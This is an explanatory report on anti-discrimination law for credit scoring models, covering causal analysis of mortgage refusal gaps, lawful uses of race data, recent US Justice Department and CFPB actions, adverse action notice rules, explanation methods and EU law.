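Causal analysis tries to separate such cases. Rajamanickam (2026), in *Decomposing Discrimination*, studied 89,465 applications for mortgages to buy homes in New York State in 2022. Lenders refused 17.0% of Black applicants and 9.5% of white applicants. After adjusting for neighbourhood, he estimated a gap of 7.9 percentage points and divided it into two parts:

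- The direct effect, 1.9 points, is the gap that would remain if Black and white applicants had the same range of financial circumstances.
- The indirect effect, 6.1 points, is the part that results from differences in their finances. The ratio of debt to income accounts for 2.4 points, credit scores for 1.6, income for 1.4 and the size of the loan relative to the home's value for 0.7.

Rajamanickam equates the direct effect with disparate treatment and the indirect effect with disparate impact, but neither pairing holds up well. If both did, a lender could use one calculation to find how much of a gap it could try to justify.

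The direct effect is whatever the recorded finances do not explain. It could include intentional discrimination, but it could also reflect cash reserves, unstable employment or incomplete applications. The data also combine many lenders, and the estimate does not adjust for which one each person chose. If Black applicants more often applied to strict lenders, this would produce a direct effect even if every lender ignored race. A lender that deliberately used debt ratios to exclude Black applicants would be engaging in disparate treatment, but the calculation would classify the effect as indirect.

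The indirect effect also differs from disparate impact, because the law forbids only unjustified disparities caused by a particular practice. Debt, income and credit scores are the easiest factors for lenders to justify, so some or even all of the 6.1 points might be lawful.

The estimates are also fragile. The 95% confidence interval for the direct effect runs from 0.1 to 3.6 points, so it barely excludes zero. The public mortgage data contain no credit scores, so Rajamanickam inferred them from interest rates for approved loans and from the stated reasons for refusal for rejected applications. This is partly circular, because it uses the reason for a refusal as evidence about its cause. He acknowledges that errors in these scores probably make the indirect effect look too small. If so, the direct effect may include some of the missing part, which undermines his description of 1.9 points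 as a conservative minimum for direct discrimination.

Rajamanickam's proof also has a gap. He says his method works even if unrecorded factors influence both an applicant's finances and the lender's decision. But the first step of the proof treats people with a given debt ratio as if it had been assigned to them at random, which is valid only if no such factors exist. For example, people with low debts may also have richer families, who help them in ways the data do not record. The calculation would then attribute some of the effect of family wealth to debt or race.

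The paper's more modest finding, that recorded finances account for most of the gap in refusals, is plausible. *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination* (2025) found a similar pattern for men and women in mortgage data from New York and Texas. Gender had little direct effect on loan amounts and preapproval, and the differences came mainly through applicants' other characteristics.

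In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2023) connect causes to the law by dividing a disparity into causal pathways, such as the effect of race on the prediction through income. Someone must then decide which pathways a business justification covers. The model must not transmit any disparity through the other pathways, and through a justified pathway it may transmit only as much as exists in the actual outcome. If differences in income lower group B's actual repayment rate by 10 points, a model that lowers the group's predicted rate by 12 points for this reason exaggerates the effect.

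This approach leads to demographic parity if no pathway is justified, and to equal predictive value, as with calibration, if all of them are. Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that the two criteria are ends of a spectrum, and that the law or public opinion determines where on it a lender should be. The theorems still apply, since no model can be at both ends. But under this approach, the parties in a lawsuit would need to argue about whether the lender may rely on income, credit history or postcode.

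*Mind the Gap* (2024) adds that a cutoff can turn a small difference in predictions into a large difference in decisions. Suppose everyone in one group has a 95% chance of repaying and everyone in another has a 90% chance. A lender with a cutoff of 91% would approve all of the first group and none of the second. Under what the paper calls weak business necessity, the lender can justify the five-point difference in predictions but not the extra disparity that the cutoff creates. Under strong business necessity, it can justify both. American courts have not drawn this distinction for credit scores. Against the weak standard, a lender would argue that it loses money on every loan below its break-even point.

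Any causal analysis requires a diagram of what causes what, and the data alone cannot prove that the diagram is right. Kumar and colleagues also report a deeper objection, that circumstances such as living in a poor neighbourhood may be part of what race means in American society rather than separate effects of it. If so, dividing a gap into "race" and "everything else" already assumes an answer to the moral question. They doubt that causal measures will be easy to use in enforcing lending law.

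## Whether a lender may use race or sex data to correct its model

A lender that wants to narrow the gap between two groups' approval rates has to know, or estimate, which group each applicant belongs to. But the ban on disparate treatment forbids it to base a decision on an applicant's group. The lender can therefore narrow the gap lawfully only if it can use group data to improve its model without treating any applicant differently because of a protected characteristic. Lawyers disagree about whether this is possible. In June 2026 the Justice Department took the strict view that neutral steps meant to shift a racial balance are discrimination.

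### Five uses of group data

One way to sort the possible uses of race or sex data is by whether an applicant would get a different decision if their group changed and the rest of their record stayed the same. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law, relies on a similar idea. If a lender ignores a trait, its decision would be the same whatever the trait was, so the trait did not cause the decision.

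| Use of group data | Example | Would changing one applicant's group change the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | Calculating an adverse impact ratio of 0.78 | No |
| Choosing between finished models | Preferring an equally accurate model with a ratio of 0.82 | No |
| Training with a disparity penalty | Minimising error + λ × disparity | No, but the model may infer the group from the record |
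| Setting separate cutoffs | 700 for group A, 670 for group B | Yes |
| Running a program for one group | Cheaper loans only for group B | Yes |

Testing is the easiest use of race or sex data to defend, because it does not change any decision and Regulation B allows self-tests. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion on employment law, criticizes federal hiring guidelines for pushing employers to study their results by race. But it also accepts statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination, and compiling them requires the same kind of study.

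Separate cutoffs for each group are clearly disparate treatment. In the earlier example of bell-shaped scores, group A averaged 700 and group B averaged 670, so cutoffs at those two points would approve half of each group. An applicant with a score of 680 would get the loan in group B but not in group A. Adding race to a model to make it more accurate is also disparate treatment, so an American lender could not lawfully decide applications with the version that Coots and colleagues calibrated by race and gender.

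Training with a disparity penalty is harder to classify. In the postcode example, an ordinary model scores southerners 12 points lower than northerners because more southerners belong to group B. A penalty could remove that difference, which would help everyone in the south, including 200 members of group A, and hurt everyone in the north, including 200 members of group B. An applicant's own group would not affect their score.

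With more inputs, a strong penalty could instead lead the model to single out group B. Suppose 512 of group B's 1,000 members have a postcode, usual shop and phone brand that are all typical of the group, while only eight members of group A have the same combination. About 70% of the people with this combination repay. If the model scored them above people who repay more often, it would come close to having a separate cutoff for group B. When a lender deliberately chooses a neutral trait as a proxy for a protected characteristic, the Office of Legal Counsel treats that trait like the characteristic itself. A developer can look for this problem by checking whether any combination of inputs scores higher than others with better repayment records.

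### The argument against choosing a model for its results

Choosing between finished models is the most disputed use, and a search for less discriminatory alternatives depends on it. Take the earlier pair of equally accurate models, in which the second approved 16 more creditworthy members of group B and 16 fewer of group A. If the groups are racial, the argument that choosing the second model is disparate treatment has five premises:

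1. A lender that adopts a neutral rule because of its effect on a racial group acts because of race.
2. The lender prefers the second model only because it approves more members of group B.
3. The choice costs 16 members of group A loans that they would have repaid.
4. The law protects members of every racial group equally.
5. Wanting to avoid a disparate impact claim does not excuse the choice.

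In its employment opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel states the first premise, that even neutral actions are intentional discrimination when "motivated by the purpose of altering racial balance".

Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam, then discarded the results because white candidates had done better than others and the city feared a disparate impact suit. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have been liable for using the results. *Ricci* also supports the fifth premise, although it leaves an exception for an employer with strong enough evidence of such liability.

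*Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) supports the fourth premise. In that case, the Supreme Court refused to impose an extra burden on members of majority groups who allege job discrimination. A similar approach in lending would let a white applicant challenge a model on the same terms as a Black applicant.

The office also relies on *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), which held the race-conscious admissions programs at Harvard and the University of North Carolina unlawful. It cites the decision for the principles that racial classifications are suspect even when an institution makes them secretly, that they need an end point, and that categories such as "Asian" and "Hispanic" are too broad. Lenders use the same categories to measure disparities. But the universities considered each applicant's race, while neither of the two credit models uses race as an input.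 The decision is therefore more relevant to separate cutoffs by race and programs for one racial group than to a choice between these models.

The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection binds governments and not private lenders, so a rejected applicant would have to sue the lender under a statute. The constitutional argument is mainly a challenge to governments that pressure lenders to consider race.

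### Replies to the argument

Defenders of model selection can answer that every applicant faces the same rule. An applicant in group A who is refused under the second model would also have been refused if they had the same record but belonged to group B. The second premise describes why the lender chose the model, but the applicant's race did not affect the model's decision.

Using the same rule for everyone is not a sufficient defence if a court focuses on why the lender adopted the rule. In Ricci v. DeStefano, New Haven discarded everyone's results on a firefighter promotion exam. No firefighter could have kept their result by being of another race, yet the Supreme Court found disparate treatment.

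The defenders have a better argument based on timing. New Haven acted after its firefighters had taken the examination and the results had shown who was in line for promotion. In *Ricci* the Court accepted that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to be fair to people of every race. A lender comparing two models during development has not yet used either to decide a real application, so nobody has qualified for a loan under the model it rejects. This defence is weaker once a model is in use. A lender that rescored pending applications and withdrew 16 approvals would look much more like New Haven.

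The Justice Department also cites fairly weak legal authority for a broader ban. Besides *Ricci*, it cites *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 voting rights case, and a justice's dissent from the Court's refusal to hear a case involving a Virginia school board. Neither case concerned a private company choosing a test or a model. In *Inclusive Communities*, by contrast, the Court accepted that housing authorities may pursue diversity by race-neutral means, and that mere awareness of race does not make such an effort unlawful.

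The third premise does not hold for every alternative. Another model in the earlier example approved 16 more members of group B and left the results for group A unchanged. It cut the lender's profit by about 5%, but no member of group A could claim to have lost a loan because of it. A lender worried about disparate treatment claims may therefore find it safer to expand lending than to redistribute approvals, even though expanding costs more.

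A lender could also use the exception in *Ricci*, if courts apply that employment standard to lending. If the lender's own search finds an equally effective alternative with a smaller disparity, it has good evidence that it could be liable for continuing to use the old model. That evidence might meet the "strong basis in evidence" standard that New Haven failed to meet.

A lender can defend a race-conscious choice as a way to avoid disparate impact liability only if it faces that liability. A mortgage lender can cite the Fair Housing Act, but a card issuer is in a weaker position, because the CFPB and the Justice Department now say that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers only intentional discrimination. If they are right, the card issuer cannot defend the choice as a way to comply with that Act. A state law might give the issuer another reason for the choice, but it cannot authorise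 a choice that federal law forbids.

### The Justice Department's two opinions

The employment opinion, dated 9 June 2026, leaves disparate impact liability in place but narrows each step of the test. An employer would need to show only that its practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. A worker would have to prove that the practice caused the disparity, then identify an alternative that serves the employer's purpose equally well, including in cost.

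If courts applied this reasoning to lending, most credit scores would be easy to justify. The Office of Legal Counsel presumes that aptitude tests and background checks are related to a job, and a court that followed its reasoning would probably presume that a credit score is related to repayment. The second model in the example could still count as an alternative because it makes as many mistakes and earns as much profit as the first, but the model that reduces the lender's profit by 5% would not.

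The office says that refusing an equally effective alternative with a smaller racial effect can support an inference of intentional discrimination. But an employer can tell that the effect is smaller only by comparing results by race. If it then switches to the alternative for that reason, it seems to be acting to alter the racial balance, which the office also calls intentional discrimination. The employer could say it only wanted to comply with the law, but New Haven gave a similar explanation and lost. The office's opinion does not explain how an employer could avoid both accusations.

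Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson, law professors at Washington University in St. Louis and Columbia, reject the opinion's constitutional argument. According to their abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), the office wrongly describes the test as a demand for racial proportionality and offers no evidence that it forces employers to discriminate. The opinion's main evidence on that point is a single case, *Ricci*. Kim and Johnson also rely on the express disparate impact provision in employment law, but that argument does not apply to lending because neither lending statute has such a provision.

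The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of 12 June on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act answered a question from the FTC and largely agrees with the CFPB's reading of the statute. It departs from the office's 2018 advice to the CFPB that the Act could reasonably be read to cover disparate impact. The office now says that in 2018 it was judging whether that reading was reasonable, and that the best reading is narrower. The FTC has said that it will no longer pursue disparate impact claims "in any context".

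Neither opinion discusses a lender choosing between credit models. Both can influence federal agencies but do not bind courts. The National Law Review notes that the employment opinion leaves private and state-law claims in place.

### The mortgage bankers' suit

A federal court in New Jersey may have to decide how far a state can push lenders towards race-conscious choices. On 3 September 2026 the Mortgage Bankers Association, a trade group with more than 2,000 members, sued the state's attorney general, Jennifer Davenport, and the director of its civil rights division (*Mortgage Bankers Association v. Davenport*). The Pacific Legal Foundation, a nonprofit law firm, represents the association for free.

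The association's argument, as described by Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, runs as follows:

1. The state's disparate impact rule lets a complainant rely on national, state or census figures instead of the lender's own applicants, without showing that the gap is large or statistically meaningful.
2. A mortgage lender must then prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed.
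3. The surest way to avoid liability is to make race-conscious choices.
4. Federal law forbids lenders to make those choices.

The association argues in its suit that the rule violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection and that federal law overrides the rule. It wants the court to strike down the whole rule, or at least the parts on housing and home lending.

Its concern about population figures is reasonable if it has described the rule correctly. Suppose half of a county's residents belong to group B, but only 200 of a lender's 1,000 applicants do. If the lender approves 64% of each group, 128 of its 640 loans go to group B. Group B makes up half the population but gets 20% of the loans, even though the lender approves both groups at the same rate. It might be reasonable to ask the lender about its advertising or branches, but a different scoring model would not necessarily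 close the gap.

The third step is less convincing. A lender can still defend a practice as necessary to a substantial interest, although the Pacific Legal Foundation says that the rule gives businesses "virtually no way to defend their legitimate interests". A lender with evidence that its model predicts default, and records of the alternatives it tested, can make this defence without treating applicants differently by race. But it has to look at results for each group to compare the alternatives, so whether the rule forces it to break federal law depends on whether choosing a model because of those results is disparate treatment.

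If that is a conflict, the federal housing statute creates a similar one, yet the Supreme Court upheld disparate impact claims under it in 2015. The association therefore needs to show that New Jersey removed the safeguards that made those claims acceptable. Its lawyers list three: proof that a specific policy caused the disparity, a fair chance for the business to defend a legitimate practice, and race-neutral remedies.

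New Jersey's standard for an alternative clearly differs from the Justice Department's. The state's civil rights division left out the words "equally effective" because it thought they could discourage businesses from adopting a less discriminatory practice that was not equal in every respect. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, warns that lenders might have to adopt less effective alternatives as a result. New Jersey could require a lender to use the model that reduces profit by 5%, although the Justice Department would let a business reject it.

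The association also objects to a clause that allows an interest in "achieving diversity" or increasing access for underrepresented groups to justify a practice. The Justice Department, by contrast, says that racial diversity cannot be a legitimate business goal in employment. The clause helps the association argue that New Jersey invites race-conscious decisions, but it is weaker evidence that the state compels them, because a lender does not have to rely on it.

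No judge had ruled on the claims when the suit was reported in September. The state does not appear to have published an answer by early December 2026.

### Special purpose credit programs

Congress allowed some openly group-based lending. Section 701(c) of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act lets a lender refuse applicants who fall outside a special purpose credit program. It covers three kinds:

- programs that a law expressly authorises for an economically disadvantaged class of people;
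- programs that a nonprofit organisation runs for its members or for an economically disadvantaged class;
- programs that a for-profit lender offers to meet "special social needs".

A 1976 Senate report described the exception as permitting and encouraging "'affirmative action' type credit programs". The report's examples included government housing subsidies for older or poorer people. Before the 2026 amendments, Regulation B also allowed programs to require participants to share a characteristic such as race, national origin or sex. For instance, a bank could offer a loan with a smaller deposit only to Black first-time buyers if it could document the need.

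In the two-group example, a bank could use such a program to lend to the 16 extra members of group B without changing its model. If each borrowed $10,000 at 10% interest, the 12 who repaid would bring in $12,000 of interest and the four who defaulted would cost the bank $40,000, for a loss of $28,000 before other costs. The bank would need the statutory exception because the program, unlike a new model, would treat two people with the same record differently because of their group.

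The CFPB has largely closed this option to for-profit lenders. Since 21 July 2026 they may not use race, colour, national origin or sex, alone or in combination, to decide who qualifies for a program. The ban does not cover age, religion, marital status or income from public assistance, although the amendments changed other conditions. NCLC says the rule "practically eliminates" for-profit programs for historically underserved groups. The ban does not apply to nonprofits or to programs authorised by law, but the Justice Department has left open whether race-based programs are constitutional.

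Federal agencies have also stopped encouraging special purpose programs. Eight agencies issued a joint statement in favour of them in February 2022. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that seven of the agencies have rescinded it together, and that the Federal Reserve withdrew it separately. The CFPB is withdrawing a 2020 advisory on how to set up such programs, according to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*.

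The exception is part of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but the Fair Housing Act has no similar clause. A nonprofit that limits home loans to one racial group could comply with the first statute and still face a claim under the second.

A for-profit lender can still try to reach a disadvantaged group through neutral criteria, such as low income or neighbourhood. In the postcode example, a program for the south would be open to 800 members of group B and 200 of group A. Its legality would depend partly on why the bank chose the south. Regulation B bans intentional proxies whether they favour or harm a group, so choosing the area because of its residents' race could break the rule even if the bank meant to help them. Choosing it because incomes are low or few banks lend there would be easier to defend, especially if the bank's planning documents gave that reason from the start.

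## The duty to give reasons for a refusal

A lender must explain each refusal to the applicant, whichever model it uses and whether or not it has adjusted the model to narrow a disparity. In the United States it does so in an adverse action notice, which gives the specific reasons for refusing credit or worsening its terms. European law gives applicants a broader right to an explanation and, in many cases, a right to have a person review the decision.

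### When a lender owes a notice

The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, part of Regulation B, gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision, and 30 days after closing an account or worsening its terms to notify the customer. The notice must either give the reasons or explain how to get them. If the applicant asks for the reasons within 60 days, the lender must provide them within 30 days. Companies with annual revenue above $1 million get reasons only if they ask in writing, and a lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year may give reasons orally.

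The duty is weaker for pricing. A lender that offers a smaller or more expensive loan than the applicant wanted must give notice only if the applicant does not accept the offer. A borrower who accepts a high rate therefore normally gets no statement of reasons under Regulation B.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act imposes a separate duty on lenders that use outside data. A lender that relied on a credit report must name the company that supplied the report and disclose any credit score it used, with up to four key factors that lowered the score (five if recent credit inquiries are among them). An applicant's rights can therefore depend on how the lender obtained the data. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives rental history as an example.

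These disclosures do not replace the reasons required by Regulation B. If a lender refuses someone because their credit report shows overdue debts, it must give those debts as the reason, not just say that it used a report.

### Drawing reasons from a scorecard

A lender that refuses credit must give "specific" reasons, including all the principal ones. These must be factors that its system actually scored. Telling applicants that they fell short of the lender's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. If an applicant passes the scoring stage but a loan officer then refuses them, the reasons must come from the officer's review. A lender that automatically rejects anyone without a green card, as Earnest did, would have to give the lack of a green card as the reason.

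Regulation B sets no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. It describes two acceptable ways to choose them. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with an average, either for people who scored at or just above the cutoff or for all applicants, and picks the factors with the largest shortfalls.

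Suppose a scorecard has three inputs and a cutoff of 200 points, and an applicant scores 160.

| Input | Applicant's points | Average just above the cutoff | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Payment record | 70 | 95 | 25 | 105 | 35 |
| Time in current job | 50 | 60 | 10 | 65 | 15 |
| Length of credit history | 40 | 47 | 7 | 80 | 40 |
| **Total** | **160** | **202** | **42** | **250** | **90** |

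The length of the applicant's credit history matters most when they are compared with all applicants, but least when they are compared with people just above the cutoff, because those people tend to have short histories too. In that second comparison, the applicant's main problem is their payment record.

A lender that gives two reasons would list payment record and time in job under the first method, and length of history and payment record under the second. Both lists comply, although the first would lead the applicant to pay bills on time and the second to wait. The first method seems more useful, because the applicant needs to reach the cutoff, not the average. But matching the payment record of people just above the cutoff would add only 25 of the 40 points the applicant needs.

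An accurate reason can also be almost useless to the applicant. The lender does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. It must disclose "age of automobile" if that was a principal reason, even if the applicant cannot see what a car's age has to do with repayment. The applicant may not know whether a newer or an older car would have helped.

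### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB issued two circulars on how these rules apply to complex models. Circular 2022-03 confirmed that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific reasons (CFPB, 2022). Having technology that was "too complicated or opaque to understand" did not excuse a lender from this duty (circular quoted in ABA Banking Journal, 2022).

The second, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), explained that a lender may not tick the nearest item on the agency's sample checklist of common reasons if it does not match the real reason. If an algorithm rejects someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be inadequate. If a card issuer cuts a customer's limit because of where they shop, "purchasing history" is probably too vague, and the issuer might have to name the type of shop or goods. The circular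 cited a 2008 complaint in which the FTC alleged that CompuCredit had limited customers' credit for shopping at places such as pawn shops and nightclubs.

The CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents on 12 May 2025, including both circulars, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) reports that the notice described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

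The duty remains, because it comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B. The 2023 circular stated that it imposed no legal requirements, and the commentary on the sample forms already warned lenders against ticking the closest reason. The CFPB's summary of its April 2026 amendments to Regulation B mentions no change to the notice rules. Lenders have mainly lost the agency's view of how the rules apply to particular cases, such as the profession example. NCLC (2025) explains how consumers' lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

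In May 2026, the CFPB dropped denial reasons from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans, a change that may matter more for detecting discrimination. Applicants are still entitled to reasons, but regulators will not be able to use this data to compare the reasons lenders give to different groups.

### Explaining a machine-learning model

In a scorecard, an input's contribution is the points assigned to it. In many machine-learning models, the effect of one input depends on the others, so lenders often use a post-hoc explanation method, which estimates each input's contribution after the model has made its prediction. The CFPB warned in a footnote to its 2022 circular that these methods only approximate the model.

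Even exact calculations can give different results. Suppose a model predicts a 4% risk of default for someone with a clean record. A recent late payment always adds 5 points to the risk. Heavy card use and a short credit history each add 1 point alone, but together they add 10. An applicant with all three problems has a predicted risk of 19%, and the lender refuses anyone above 12%. The table shows three ways to measure each problem's contribution in percentage points.

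| Method | Late payment | Heavy card use | Short history |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Add the problem to a clean record | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove the problem from the applicant's record | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Average the effect over every order of adding the problems | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The late payment ranks first by one method, last by another and ties with the others by the third. The third method computes Shapley values, which the popular explanation tool SHAP is based on. If the lender used the first method and gave the late payment as the main reason, an applicant who fixed only that would still have a predicted risk of 14% and be refused again. Reducing their card use would lower the risk to 10%, and they would get the loan.

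Experiments on real data have found similar problems. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared popular explanation methods on several datasets, including one of German loan applicants, and found that they often differed on which inputs mattered most. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that discriminated on real records but not on the artificial records that the two explanation tools use to probe a model. The tools' explanations often hid the discrimination. Neither study measured how often lenders' actual notices are wrong.

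A lender can test a stated reason by improving the corresponding input in the applicant's record and running the model again. If improving the inputs for several stated reasons together still does not change the decision, the notice probably omits something important.

### Reasons from a model adjusted for fairness

A lender that adjusts a model to narrow a disparity can still give true reasons for a refusal, as long as they describe the adjusted model. If a lender removes postcodes and retrains the model, inputs that correlate with postcode may gain weight. The lender then has to recalculate the averages it uses to choose reasons, or its notices will describe the old model.

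The notice does not have to explain why the lender chose that model. Of the two equally accurate models described earlier, the second refuses 16 creditworthy members of group A whom the first would have approved. The lender could truthfully tell each of them that their credit history was too short, without mentioning that it chose the second model for its higher adverse impact ratio.

Refusals are harder to explain when a lender uses separate cutoffs for different groups. If it refuses someone in group A whose score would have been high enough in group B, listing the factors that lowered the score would omit the applicant's group, which decided the outcome. But naming the group would admit disparate treatment. Hardt and colleagues' simulated lender needed to make some decisions at random to achieve equalised odds, but if a lender refuses one of two applicants with identical records by lot,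 nothing in that person's record explains the refusal.

Specific reasons can also help applicants detect discrimination. A notice that names an applicant's college or the shops they use might reveal a proxy that "insufficient income" would hide. But each applicant sees only their own notice, so they cannot tell whether the lender treats similar people in other groups differently.

### When a credit score is itself a decision

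The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In its *SCHUFA* judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU, 2023) considered whether this restriction applies to a company that calculates a credit score but does not make the loan.

SCHUFA is a private German company that sells credit information. A lender refused a woman a loan on the basis of SCHUFA's information, and she then asked the company what data it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but withheld the inputs and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers made the actual decisions. The German court handling the case saw a gap in this argument, because SCHUFA would not have to explain the lender's decision, and the lender could not explain how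 SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court in the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. Such scoring is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. When a company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

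A European score seller can therefore have direct duties to the people it scores, while an American one may fall outside the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. However, the judgment gives no percentage for "strongly", so it is unclear whether the ruling covers a score sold to a bank whose staff review every low-scoring applicant and approve a third of them.

### What a European explanation must contain

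In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The assessment firm told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information she received showed that her credit standing was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

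An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the firm should disclose her data, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check the calculation.

The CJEU held that the customer had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says it could be appropriate to tell people how much different data would have changed the result. In the machine-learning example, the lender could tell the applicant that lower card use would have led to an approval. American notices do not have to include this, although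 it would make many of them more useful.

A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

### Human review

The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, goes further than the GDPR by covering creditworthiness assessments that involve automated processing even if a person makes the final decision. Applicants can give the lender their own view, request a review of both the assessment and the decision, and ask for a clear explanation that includes the logic and risks of the processing. The AI Act of 2024 also gives applicants a right to have the lender explain the AI system's role and the main elements of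 the decision, unless other EU law already provides that right.

Some American applicants may also be able to request a human review. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that Colorado's Department of Law has adopted rules on when a company may decline such a request.

A reviewer can correct errors that the model cannot detect, such as a late payment that belongs to someone else. But review also brings back the discretion that the CFPB associates with disparate treatment. The lender therefore needs to record why reviewers changed or confirmed each decision and check whether they overturn refusals more often for some groups than for others.

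## European and British rules

The EU and Britain ban the same two kinds of discrimination as traditional American law, under different names. Direct discrimination, the counterpart of disparate treatment, means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination, the counterpart of disparate impact, means applying a neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage without adequate justification. Neither has followed the recent American retreat from banning disparate impact. The EU has also begun to regulate which data lenders may use and how developers must check credit models for bias.

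### The two tests in EU law

Most EU anti-discrimination rules come from directives, which member states must write into their own laws. The directive on racial and ethnic origin dates from 2000. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria* (2015), a judgment about electricity meters, sets out its two definitions. Applied to lending, they are:

- A lender discriminates directly if it treats an applicant less favourably, on grounds of racial or ethnic origin, than it treats or would treat someone else in a comparable situation.
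- A lender discriminates indirectly if an "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" would put people of a particular origin at a disadvantage. It has a defence if it pursues a legitimate aim by means that are "appropriate and necessary".

A lender cannot justify direct racial discrimination on commercial grounds. The directive allows exceptions only for genuine job requirements and for positive action by member states to make up for past disadvantage.

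The defence to indirect discrimination is called proportionality. In the two-group example, avoiding bad debts would be a legitimate aim, and the cutoff is an appropriate means if people below it default more often. The cutoff is necessary only if the lender has no equally suitable option that does less harm. The equally accurate model with a ratio of 0.82 would therefore seriously weaken the lender's defence.

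Langenbucher adds that the disadvantage must be proportionate to the aim. A court could in principle reject an input that improves prediction if the improvement is small and the harm is large. In an earlier example, one input saved the lender $20,000 on $12.8 million of lending but reduced the adverse impact ratio from 0.86 to 0.78. The American test, as Judge Donato described it, has no separate step for weighing the improvement against the harm.

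The burden of proof also favours applicants more than most American rules do. Once an applicant establishes facts from which a court may presume discrimination, the lender must prove that it did not discriminate, which includes proving any justification it offers. National courts must make sure that a company's refusal to disclose information does not defeat the directive's purpose. A lender that keeps its model secret may find it harder to rebut the presumption, though this rule does not give applicants a right to inspect the model.

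### Which characteristics are covered

Outside employment, the EU's equal-treatment directives protect people only from discrimination by race, ethnic origin and sex. The directive on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation applies only to work, so for many years a borrower refused credit because of age or religion had to rely on national law. The new consumer credit directive fills much of this gap, but not for mortgages.

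| Characteristic | Equal-treatment directives on goods and services | Consumer credit directive |
|---|---|---|
| Race and ethnic origin | Yes, since 2000 | Yes |
| Sex | Yes, since 2004 | Yes |
| Age, disability, religion, sexual orientation | No | Yes |
| Nationality, place of residence | No | Yes |
| Language, property, social origin, political opinion | No | Yes |

Langenbucher doubts that the two older directives cover ordinary loans. They apply to services "available to the public", while a lender decides on each loan according to the applicant's personal circumstances. The directive on sex discrimination also preserves people's freedom to choose whom they contract with.

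These doubts seem overstated. The sex directive protects that freedom only if the choice is not based on sex. In *CHEZ*, the CJEU refused to read the scope of the race directive narrowly. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Council Directive 2004/113/EC to insurance* (2011) also describe the sex directive as regulating insurance "and other related financial services", so its drafters did not exclude services just because they assess risk individually.

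### Accurate statistics and sex

The sex directive generally prevents insurers from charging men and women different premiums. It originally let member states choose, by December 2007, to keep an exemption. According to the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres*, the exemption applied only where "relevant and accurate actuarial and statistical data" showed that sex was a determining factor. A Belgian consumer organisation and two individuals challenged Belgium's use of the exemption.

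The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) struck down the exemption in March 2011, with effect from 21 December 2012, in *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and Others v Conseil des ministres*, usually called *Test-Achats*. According to the CJEU's official summary, the directive's purpose was equal premiums for men and women, and it treated their situations as comparable. An exemption with no time limit therefore worked against that purpose and was incompatible with the equality provisions of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

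The court struck down the exemption even though it required accurate statistics and the court did not dispute the insurers' figures. The judgment depended on the directive's own commitment to equal premiums and on the exemption's lack of an end date, so it does not establish that statistics can never justify different treatment.

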